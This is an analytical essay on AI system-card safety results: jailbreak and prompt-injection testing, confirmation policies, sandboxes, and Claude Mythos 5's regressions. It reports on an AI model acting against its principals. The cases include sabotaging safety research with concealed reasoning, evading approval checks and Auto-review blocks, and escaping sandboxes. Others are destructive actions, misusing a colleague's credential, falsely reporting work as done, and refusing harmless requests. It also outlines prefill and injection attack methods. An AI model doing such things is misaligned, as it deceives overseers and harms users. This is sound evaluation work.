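There are three reasons to think that much of the improvement is real. First, Astra did more than memorise the attacks used in its training, because it also refused most prompts from a program it had not trained against. Those prompts made up half of each set. Astra failed on 2.7% of all the high-risk biology prompts, so even if all the failures were in the unfamiliar half, it refused 94.6% of that half. The same calculation gives at least 83% for cyber attacks.

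Second, the attacks weren't aimed at any of the three GPT-6 models, yet the models' scores differ considerably. GPT-6 Luna refused 73.8% of the high-risk biology attacks, 23.5 percentage points less than Astra, so this shared advantage cannot account for Astra's whole score. However, a model can do well on this test by refusing too much. OpenAI thinks this may explain some of Luna's higher scores, and Luna did better than GPT-6 Sol on cyber attacks.

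The third reason is a separate test with automated attackers that read the model's replies and change their approach over several turns. They were therefore attacking Astra itself, not just repeating prompts designed for its predecessors. OpenAI had also kept these attackers out of training. When an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than the earlier models on this test too. This is the most convincing of the three reasons because a real attacker also learns from each refusal.

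The cyber results probably give the least distorted comparison within the fixed test, because GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of those attacks even though they were aimed at earlier GPT models. Astra's failure rate was 8.5%, about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's 41%. That improvement is large but much smaller than the one for biology, and cyber is Astra's weakest category in the table. Cyber is also the only area in which OpenAI rates the model as Critical, so Astra depends most on the protections around it where its abilities are most dangerous.

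### Attacks on the complete system

OpenAI also tested Astra with its safeguards on. Known cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits, but a search for new techniques found some that got the model to help develop such exploits. OpenAI says it added mitigations and is still testing them against new attacks. It does not say how many jailbreaks the search found or how often they worked after the mitigations were added.

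Much of this testing was harder for the safeguards than a real attack would be. The attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, so they could see why an attack had failed and adjust it. One part of the automated search used about 200,000 chip-hours, excluding the computation that the attacking programs used, so this figure is not comparable to the 700,000 for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also says that its newer attack programs, such as GPT-Red, accomplish more with the same computing power.

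Four private red-teaming organisations then attacked Astra and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. They had worked with the company on earlier models and had better access than an ordinary user, because OpenAI told them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack.

Their result depends on what OpenAI counts as a serious jailbreak. OpenAI first asks how much prohibited help a jailbreak unlocks. If it unlocks enough, the company measures how much the jailbreak damages the model's abilities. For cyber attacks, it does this by running a small part of ExploitBench and then the whole test. This is a reasonable way to rank jailbreaks, because one that gets past the safeguards but leaves the model unable to write a working exploit is of little use to an attacker. But the four organisations may have found jailbreaks that fell short of the criteria. Without the number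 of hours they spent, it is also hard to judge how much their failure to find a serious one shows.

OpenAI's results do not necessarily conflict with those of the four organisations. OpenAI's attackers had information that the others lacked, and the company may have fixed the jailbreaks it found before the others tried. OpenAI's search is the better guide to whether such jailbreaks exist, because an outsider with enough time may find by trial and error what the company found with privileged access.

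SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, provides the only outside figures for how the complete system handles both harmful and harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about half as many got an answer. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. OpenAI's own test found a smaller rise in refusals of harmless biology questions, from 1.1% to 2.2%, but it used different questions and tested only the model. SecureBio's result is closer to what a student or scientist would experience.

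As with Anthropic's classifiers, the extra refusals affect far more requests than the extra protection does, because harmful requests are rare. The refusals are probably still justified for questions that could help someone start an epidemic.

The complete system refused 82.9% of SecureBio's harmful requests, while the bare model refused 97.3% of the jailbreaks on high-risk biology. The rates probably differ because SecureBio and OpenAI disagree about which questions are dangerous. OpenAI based its test on its own policy, whereas SecureBio chose requests it thought a model should refuse, some of which OpenAI may allow on purpose. SecureBio has also noted, about GPT-5.6 Sol, that the answers it counts as failures vary considerably in risk, so the 17.1% of requests that Astra didn't refuse is not the chance that it will help someone make a weapon.

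The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Astra stays within its instructions and how easily people can monitor it, but OpenAI reports no attempt by the institute to jailbreak Astra. This is a significant gap in the public evidence. The institute had taken six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every request it tried, and repeating the test on Astra would show whether finding one now takes much longer.

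### The internal report and the corrections to the card

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote an internal Safeguards Report, which its Safety Advisory Group used in making a recommendation to the company's leadership. The leadership then decided that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. That decision was not based on the public system card, whose safeguards chapter summarizes the report but omits details that might help attackers. OpenAI had followed a similar procedure for GPT-5.5.

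Some omissions are easy to justify on this ground, since a description of a working jailbreak would help people copy it, and a detailed account of how a terrorist might use the model could give someone ideas. OpenAI showed its detailed biological scenarios to a few trusted outsiders for comment, which is a good compromise. The reason is less persuasive for omitting the number of jailbreaks the automated search found, the share that still worked after the mitigations, or the hours the four organisations spent. These figures would help an attacker very little, but readers need them to judge how hard Astra is to jailbreak.

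OpenAI published some unfavourable results, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning gives monitors less evidence of misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

OpenAI also keeps a dated log of changes to the card. In the clearest correction, on 22 September, it replaced Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the earlier runs wrongly. The log omits the old scores, so readers who did not save the first version cannot tell how large the error was.

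Two changes on 9 September dealt with how to interpret the results. OpenAI explained which of its tests for unauthorised behaviour it had created after training Astra, and added that a model that never fails such a test may still misbehave elsewhere. It also clarified a section on models that think about how someone will grade them, and removed a chart it thought was confusing. These changes matter even if every number in the card was correct, because some of Astra's best results are scores of zero failures.

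OpenAI also updated several of these tests on 22 September and put the new results in an appendix, leaving the old ones in the main text. The card therefore contains two figures for how often GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety check that had refused it permission: 5% in the original test and 7.3% in the updated one. A figure quoted from the card is ambiguous unless it comes with the test version as well as the model. None of the logged corrections affected the jailbreak results.

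## AI agents: prompt injection and confirmation rules

The jailbreak tests for GPT-5.5 and Astra covered users seeking prohibited help. An AI agent that reads email, browses the web and makes purchases also has to resist strangers, who may not have an account with the developer. It can also do damage without an attacker, for example by misunderstanding its task and sending a file to the wrong person. Training has recently made agents much better at avoiding both problems, but they still fail often enough that developers also restrict what an agent can do without permission.

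### Why an agent can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize an inbox. One of the emails the agent reads contains hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. If the attack succeeds, the agent forwards them as if the user had asked it to.

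A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream, whereas an ordinary program can display a customer's message without treating it as a command. Developers mark each piece of text as coming from them, the user or an outside source, and train the model to give outside text less authority. But the model sometimes gives those marks too little weight.

Users often want an agent to follow some of the instructions in outside text. Someone might ask it to install a program using the steps on a website, or to do whatever their manager asked for in the latest email. The developer therefore can't solve prompt injection by training the model to ignore all such instructions, and the agent has to infer which ones the user would endorse.

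Models do better when an instruction's source is enough to determine whether to follow it. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. OpenAI found a smaller gap with Astra. In its automated tests, the model resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions and 99.79% of attacks in outside content, up from 96.23% for the latter.

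A filter that looks for harmful content, such as weapons or malware, does little to stop an injected request to forward some emails. The request contains nothing dangerous, and users make similar ones every day. It is harmful here only because the user didn't make it.

Banning accounts doesn't work well either, because an attacker doesn't need one and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. OpenAI now compares prompt injection to the social engineering that fraudsters use on employees (Lang, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*). The comparison is good because a sensible company trains its staff to recognise fraud but also limits how much any one of them can pay out. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

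### What 15 attempts reveal about one

Gray Swan, the company that tested Astra for prompt injection, runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents, and it builds a benchmark from the attacks. It tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from the first months of 2026. These covered coding, using software tools and controlling a computer through its screen, and aimed at harms such as data theft, data destruction and unauthorised payments. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

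If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then:

P(at least one success in 15) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

This gives a p of about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for Sol. But the attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the extreme case, Astra would fail on the first attempt in 8.5% of scenarios and never fail in the rest, so a single attempt would succeed as often as 15 do. Astra's true rate for one attempt is therefore between 0.6% and 8.5%.

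Other results show how far such attempts are from being independent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes Gray Swan's results for GPT-5.6 Sol on an earlier edition of the benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older Claude model, and the technology site VentureBeat gives some for Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its screen.

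| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Expected success if independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

Repeated attempts help the attacker less than the formula predicts, because the scenarios where the first few attempts fail tend to be the hard ones. For the same reason, using the formula to work backwards from the success rate over repeated attempts understates the rate for a single attempt. Sol's 20.0% would give 1.5% per attempt, about half the rate that Gray Swan measured.

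For an attacker who sends one email to many people, the single-attempt rate matters more. The expected number of victims is that rate multiplied by the number of agents that read the email, whether or not the failures are independent. At 0.6%, the lowest rate consistent with Astra's result, the attacker could expect about six victims if 1,000 agents read the email. Most real attacks would probably succeed less often, because Gray Swan chooses attacks that have worked on several models.

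Rates also vary widely with the design of the test. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task that included a simulated message board, where planted messages encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol did so in 11% of the runs in which it found the board. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

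### Anthropic's results with and without added safeguards

Anthropic adds two protections against prompt injection to many of its agent products. Probes inspect what a tool returns, such as a web page, and flag text that resembles a planted instruction before the model acts on it. In "auto mode", a classifier also blocks potentially dangerous actions. For example, it may stop an agent from forwarding emails even if the probes missed the instruction to do so.

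The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and 10 in the browser. All the models used extended thinking. The added safeguards were probes alone in coding and computer use, and auto mode in the browser.

| Setting | Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
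|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 0.09% (5 of 40) |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Browser | Mythos 5 | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

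In the browser, auto mode stopped nearly every attack on models that were easy to hijack without it. This is a recent improvement. In an earlier browser test with Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that its original safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%.

The Decoder was too optimistic in suggesting that Opus 5 may have solved the problem in browsers. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.8%. Anthropic says in its Fable 5.1 card that it first generated its browser attacks by testing an older model, Opus 4.7, so they may show little about how auto mode would cope with attacks written specifically to defeat it.

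The coding results are less reassuring. With probes on, only about 2% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but a persistent attacker still got through in 18 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic points out that the attacker had an unusual advantage because Gray Swan had trained its attack program on the same 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models. A real attacker usually can't practise on the target or try 200 times without someone noticing.

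A safeguard against cyber and biological misuse may also have made prompt injection more likely to succeed. When Anthropic's classifiers for such misuse block a request to Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic first included this fallback in its coding test in September. Opus 5's attack success rate without probes rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68%, while Sonnet 5's hardly changed. Opus 4.8's rates in July were 7% to 17%, so the fallback is a likely cause of the increase. Anthropic also corrected an error in the earlier tests, but it affected only the runs labelled "without thinking". On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, however, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded about equally often whether or not the fallback answered.

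Anthropic has released newer models since these tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow certain malicious instructions. Anthropic then published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November.

### Comparing OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's

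Only the Gray Swan benchmark allows a reasonable comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's September results use 1,804 attacks from the same competitions as OpenAI's 1,810, so the two sets are probably almost identical. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 8.5% against Astra.

The test conditions differed slightly. OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with its safeguards enabled, while Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their misuse classifiers and the fallback, but without probes or any other protection specific to prompt injection. This difference should have put Claude at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why Fable 5.1 did better.

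Chance might explain some of the gap. Anthropic's version of the benchmark has only 37 scenarios. If OpenAI's has the same number, the difference between 1.0% and 8.5% amounts to fewer than three scenarios in which the attacker always succeeds. Fable 5.1 was probably more resistant to these attacks than Astra, but the benchmark is too small to show by how much. Ranking Astra and Opus 5 would be even less certain.

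Scores from different editions of the benchmark are not comparable, even for the same model. Opus 5 scored 2.0% in July, when the benchmark had 28 scenarios, and 4.8% in September. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's July card and 27.0% in OpenAI's September card.

A model that scores well on fixed attacks may also still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. In the coding part of Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts. But in the separate coding test, Gray Swan's trained attack program succeeded on 9.26% of single attempts. Astra's 8.5% is therefore best read as a measure of its resistance to one collection of known attacks.

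### Asking the user first

OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval, such as before making a purchase or sending certain messages. To measure its effect, OpenAI had agents do tasks in workplace software such as email, project management and sales applications. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar files or contacts, and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. The table shows how often the agents did something they shouldn't have.

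| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(Some rates are higher than the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI calculated each one only over the tasks that tested for that outcome.)

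The policy prevented more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures but only about an eighth of Astra's. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, so the improvement in the model reduced failures more than the policy did. OpenAI trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions, and it probably already asks for confirmation in many of the cases where the policy would require it.

The policy can only help when the agent recognises that an action needs approval. A payment is easy to recognise, and the policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about 80%. Data exfiltration, the transfer of private information to someone who shouldn't have it, can happen through a step that looks routine, such as sharing a folder. The policy reduced exfiltration by only 38% for Sol. Astra's exfiltration rate rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, which is too small a change to suggest that the policy made things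 worse.

Dropping the rule for Astra would still be a mistake. It reduced the model's unauthorised transactions by more than a third, and avoiding payments that may be hard to reverse is worth a few extra questions. For data exfiltration, OpenAI would do better to limit which files the agent can open and where it can send them. The rule is also more valuable for weaker models. With it, GPT-5.6 Terra, which is less capable than Sol, had rates of 4.6% for both unauthorised transactions and data exfiltration, nearly as low as Astra's. A business that builds an agent on a cheaper model therefore has a strong reason to include such a rule.

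These results have two limits. OpenAI does not report how often the agents stopped to ask, and an agent could get a perfect score by asking before every step. The test also measures mistakes more than attacks. Because the policy is a set of instructions to the model, a planted instruction that takes control of the agent might also get it to act without asking.

### When users approve too much

A confirmation request protects the user only if the user reads it:

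share of harmful actions stopped = share the agent asks about × share the user then refuses

A stricter confirmation policy can make an agent less safe if it mainly adds questions about harmless actions. Anthropic acknowledges that constant requests can tire people and make them pay less attention to what they approve, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent asks about 90% of harmful actions. If the user refuses 90% of those requests, the rule stops 81% of harmful actions. If the user has approved hundreds of harmless requests and now refuses only half of the harmful ones, it stops 45%.

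Some early agents had limits that didn't require constant approval. When Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension in August 2025, it blocked the agent from some types of website, including financial services. Blocking prevents harm on those sites, but a planted instruction can still reach the agent through an ordinary page or email. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise certain tasks, such as sending email. Supervision gives the user a chance to notice a hijacked agent, but it removes much of the benefit of delegating the work.

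Developers increasingly have a second model decide whether to allow an agent's actions. In Codex, OpenAI's Auto-review checks certain commands that would run outside a restricted environment and blocks those it considers unsafe. Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. This spares users many interruptions, but it relies on the agent accepting a refusal. When Auto-review blocked a command from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model occasionally tried again, usually with a very similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the check. Astra made no such attempts, but in a separate test with low-stakes barriers, such as "access denied" errors, it looked for a way around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

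The more reliable approach is to put a technical limit on what the agent can reach. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts an agent's access to files and the network, so the user can let it work inside without approving each step. The sandbox has to be secure, because some models will use gaps they find. For its Siren evaluation, published in November 2026, Anthropic gave six Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Mythos 5 misused resources from outside the permitted area in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while the rates for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models were between 0.6% and 1.6%. The models ran without the safeguards of the released products, so these rates do not apply to everyday use.

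Stating the rules explicitly reduced the number of attempts, but Anthropic warns customers in its documentation not to treat the model's behaviour as a security control. It advises them to allow network connections only to the destinations an agent needs and to review these permissions regularly. Even a short list of destinations leaves some risk, because permission to connect to a site covers everything the agent might do there. For example, an agent allowed to download software from a code-sharing site might also be able to upload a private file to it.

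## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: weaknesses stated in a system card

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it published a 319-page system card in which it acknowledged that the new model was worse than some of its predecessors in several respects. The model was more easily led astray when someone else wrote harmful text in its name, a technique called prefill. It also sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while carrying out a user's task. Anthropic deals with some of the model's weaknesses in its products, so how much they matter depends on how a person accesses the model.

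### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards and users. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software, and planned a similar trusted access programme for biologists. Fable 5 is for the general public. Its classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities (distillation), and work on building frontier AI models.

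When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. On the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason, though customers can choose to have an older model answer.

This greatly reduces what a Fable user can do in cybersecurity. In Anthropic's test on known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, without some of the browser's usual protections, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. But anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers can use the stronger model. The UK's AI Security Institute took a few hours to get Fable to answer single questions about cyber attacks. After about two more days, it sometimes got Fable through several steps of a malicious agent task, though not reliably through a whole one. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released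 the model.

A researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable and that the others contained only general information that was already public.

Anyone who stole the model's weights could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological capabilities this way. Such a theft would be serious because the model may substitute for some scarce expertise. In an exercise on crop disease, two of the three teams of generalist biologists using Mythos 5 did better than all three teams that included specialists.

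Anthropic suspended all outside access to both versions of the model, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July, according to the notice reproduced by Willison in *Quoting Claude Opus 5 system prompt*. Anthropic used the same two-name arrangement for the model's successors.

### The main regressions

Anthropic measured most of the model's weaknesses on Mythos 5, because Fable's classifiers would have hidden some of them. The table shows results from five tests. Four measure how often each model behaved badly, and the fifth measures how often it could tell a test from real use. Lower is better in all five.

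| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued sabotaging safety research when shown a history of having done so | 14% | 2% | 1% |
| Did not refuse a malicious request as a coding agent | 9.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Did not refuse a malicious task when controlling a computer | 14.3% | 6.3% | 18.3% |
| Handled a long conversation about suicide or self-harm inappropriately | 46% | 30% | 39% |
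| Told real use apart from a synthetic copy when asked to | 84% | 72% | 78% |

Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, in every row. The self-harm result is the least certain. Its margin of error implies a sample of only about 50 conversations, so the difference from Mythos Preview could be due to chance.

The last row affects how far to trust the others, because a model that can recognise a test may behave better there than in real use. The 84% comes from the UK institute, which showed Mythos 5 pairs of examples and asked it to pick the real one, so guessing would score 50%. Mythos 5 almost never mentioned being tested when nobody asked, but the institute warns that a model might suspect a test and act on that suspicion without mentioning it.

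In its launch announcement, Anthropic inferred that Fable's alignment would be similar to Mythos's because they share the same underlying model. That inference is sound when the classifiers don't intervene. In a smaller set of about 440 investigations per model, all designed to elicit misuse, Anthropic left the safeguards on, and Opus 4.8 took over in more than half of the Fable conversations. Fable was less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 overall.

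### Prefill: closing an interface

A chat model receives the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, as text to continue. With prefill, the caller writes some of the model's side. In partial-turn prefill, the caller writes the start of an answer and the model completes it. Developers used this for harmless purposes, such as making an answer begin in a particular data format. But if the caller writes an opening that agrees to a harmful request, the model may continue it instead of refusing.

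Anthropic has not generally let outsiders use partial-turn prefill since Claude Opus 4.6, several months before Mythos 5, and its API rejects such requests with an error. Anthropic does not explain the decision in the card. Removing the feature blocks this technique for every harmful subject without retraining the model or building a classifier, which would make mistakes, but it also takes a useful feature away from legitimate customers. The model may be as susceptible as before, so someone who stole the weights could still use the technique.

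Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is susceptible to full-turn prefill, in which the caller invents complete earlier answers from the model. Anthropic tested for this in an automated audit of about 2,900 sessions per model. One AI model played the user and could insert harmful answers into the conversation, and Mythos Preview scored how the tested model behaved afterwards. Mythos 5 was about as susceptible as the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, and more so than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

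This interface is much harder to close. A customer's software normally sends the whole conversation with each request, and there are good reasons to alter it, such as shortening a long history. Anthropic's fallback also has Opus 4.8 continue conversations that Fable has partly written. To rule out invented answers in the history, Anthropic would have to keep its own record of every conversation and reject any history that did not match. It would be less disruptive to train the model to resist invented answers or to filter the results.

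The UK institute's test, in the table's first row, used full-turn prefill to give each model a history in which it was an AI research agent that had already started to undermine safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time. In 69% of those cases where the history included reasoning, the model's reasoning did not match its visible output, which suggests that it was concealing what it was doing. The institute found no sabotage when the model started the work without such a history.

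Anthropic does not consider the result "actively dangerous" because the situation was artificial. The institute agrees that the model may never encounter such a history in real use, but calls the increase noteworthy because an agent could reach a similar point through a misunderstanding or a series of small bad decisions. This concern seems reasonable for agents that work for hours, because each mistake they make becomes part of the text they continue. Anthropic's other tests show that Mythos 5 makes such mistakes.

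### Reckless and destructive actions

To study destructive actions, Anthropic collected real internal sessions in which Claude coding agents had done damage without permission, for example by deleting files or changing a live database. It cut off each session just before the damage and let Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 continue for up to eight actions in a simulated environment. Models are more likely to act destructively when they continue their own sessions, so Anthropic used sessions from several Claude models and averaged the results.

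Mythos 5 acted destructively about as often as Mythos Preview, but its actions tended to have wider effects, such as changing a shared database instead of local code. It acted destructively, bypassed safeguards, and went beyond what the user had requested more often than Opus 4.8 did.

The test starts at moments when an earlier agent went wrong, so it is better for comparing models than for estimating how often damage occurs. Anthropic says destructive behaviour is rare in absolute terms and that it flags only 1–2% of sessions. When it monitored internal use, it found Mythos 5 getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a completion is a single output and an agent may produce hundreds in one session. If each session had 200 completions and each completion carried an independent 0.01% risk, about 2% of sessions would include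 such an incident.

Anthropic also used Claude to look for errors in 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 by its staff. The model stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 of them, reported unfinished or unchecked work as done in 16, and worked around a block in nine. In one of these nine cases, code written by an agent needed two approvals instead of one, so the model tried to attribute its code to a human colleague, but a permission check stopped it.

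In some cases the model appeared to recognise that what it was doing was wrong. During a simulated task, it found another employee's access credential, described using it as "ethically questionable" in its reasoning, and used it anyway. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated businesses, found that when Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. It did so after describing price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Teaching a model to recognise misconduct is therefore not enough to prevent it, although Fable refused to commit insurance fraud in the same simulation.

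### Why the app is safer than the API

Anthropic's own chat product, claude.ai, adds a system prompt with safety instructions. Customers who build on the API start without it. Anthropic tested Fable 5 both ways with its classifiers on:

| Fable 5 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to single harmful requests | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.01% | 0.49% |
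| Safe responses to risky requests about disordered eating | 97.88% | 99.67% |
| Long conversations on child safety handled appropriately | 88% | 96% |
| Long conversations on suicide and self-harm handled appropriately | 58% | 96% |

The system prompt halved the rate of unsafe responses to single harmful requests, from about 3.1% to 1.5%. It also raised the rate of refusals of harmless requests from about one in 10,000 to one in 200. It helped much more in conversations about suicide and self-harm, where the failure rate fell from 42% to 4%. That difference is too large to be due to chance, even with only about 50 conversations.

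Fable's classifiers contributed little to these results. Without a system prompt, Fable responded safely to 96.94% of single harmful requests. Mythos 5, which had no classifiers, responded safely to 97.09%. A company would be mistaken to rely on the classifiers to protect a distressed user.

The gap also appears in Claude Opus 5. In its card for that model, released in July, Anthropic reports that the claude.ai system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in single exchanges and longer conversations. NeuralTrust, a security company, notes that Anthropic advises API customers to add comparable safeguards themselves.

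Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its app, including the one in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), so a company can use them as a starting point for its own. The company should also check details that the app's prompt corrects. Without that prompt, for example, Fable may refer people with eating disorders to a helpline that no longer operates. In a small number of child-safety tests, the summary of the model's reasoning contained sensitive material that the final answer left out, so Anthropic advises customers to limit who can see these summaries.

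Copying the prompt is not enough, because its effect depends on the model, the product and the behaviour it is meant to change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 85% of child-safety conversations appropriately on claude.ai, compared with 92% on the API. Fable's prompt reduced several problems in conversations about self-harm, but it was less effective at stopping the model from endorsing self-harm as a way of coping. Anthropic may address that problem in training. A company therefore has to test its complete product, preferably with long conversations as well as single questions.

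xAI puts its own safety instructions in front of every API conversation, and customers can add to them but not remove them. Anthropic's approach gives customers more control, which a hospital or a crisis service may need. It is riskier for a small company that never reads the system card. A default safety prompt that customers could replace would protect such companies better while leaving the others free to write their own.

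### What readers can check

Outsiders can test Fable 5 themselves, and some of the tools are public. Meridian Labs, a non-profit, and the UK institute used one of these tools, Petri, to compare Mythos 5 with models from other developers in 173 scenarios. They found that Mythos 5 was roughly tied with other recent Claude models as the best aligned on nearly all measures. But most people don't have access to Mythos 5, so they cannot repeat the tests in subjects where Fable's classifiers intervene.

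Statements from outside testers are the most valuable evidence in the card, because Anthropic included unfavourable findings and doubts about the tests. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR added that it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to make a more confident assessment.

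Readers have to take Anthropic's word for most of the rest, including the monitoring of internal use and the sample of 886 sessions. Claude models also did much of the scoring, so the results may reflect those models' blind spots. Anthropic checked for one such problem, a bias towards other Claude models, and did not think it explained much of the new model's strong scores on a test of its values.

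Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions. The review called the chapter fair, though Anthropic thought the tone a little too warm. A favourable review by the company's own model is weak evidence, but its reservations are more informative. They show that staff had expected some of the regressions as side effects of other improvements, and that the chapter does not explain the decisions behind them.

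Anthropic's overall conclusion in June was that its models posed a "very low" risk of serious harm from misaligned actions. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised the rating to "low" after disclosing incidents. The June rating was a judgement based on what the company knew at the time, so it deserves less weight than the individual test results.

### What a card should withhold

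Anthropic's instructions for the review gave three reasons for leaving information out: it is commercially sensitive, it would draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or it lacks enough evidence for the company to stand behind it. Leaving out poorly supported claims needs little defence, but commercial secrecy and security should be judged separately. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or methods. For competitive reasons, the company also keeps private most of its measures of how much AI speeds up its own research. Keeping such information from rivals may be legitimate, but it does little to protect the public from attackers.

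The security argument for withholding details is strongest for working jailbreaks and detailed biological results. Developers also have a good reason to keep test scenarios private, since later models might learn them in training and then score well without being safer. Attackers can learn where to concentrate their efforts even from a general statement that a model is susceptible to prefill.

Describing a general weakness in a system card probably helps customers more than attackers, as long as the developer does not publish the successful prompts. Attackers can discover the weakness by trying it, while customers may not know to look for it. A company that learns about the prefill problem can keep conversation histories on its own servers, so that users cannot fake the model's earlier answers.

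Developers can also publish the kind of testing figures that OpenAI left out of its card for Astra without obviously helping attackers. Anthropic reports that its public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts and some 1,000 hours of work, and produced two jailbreaks for particular tasks but no universal one. It also says that the participants had no API access and were attacking Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards.

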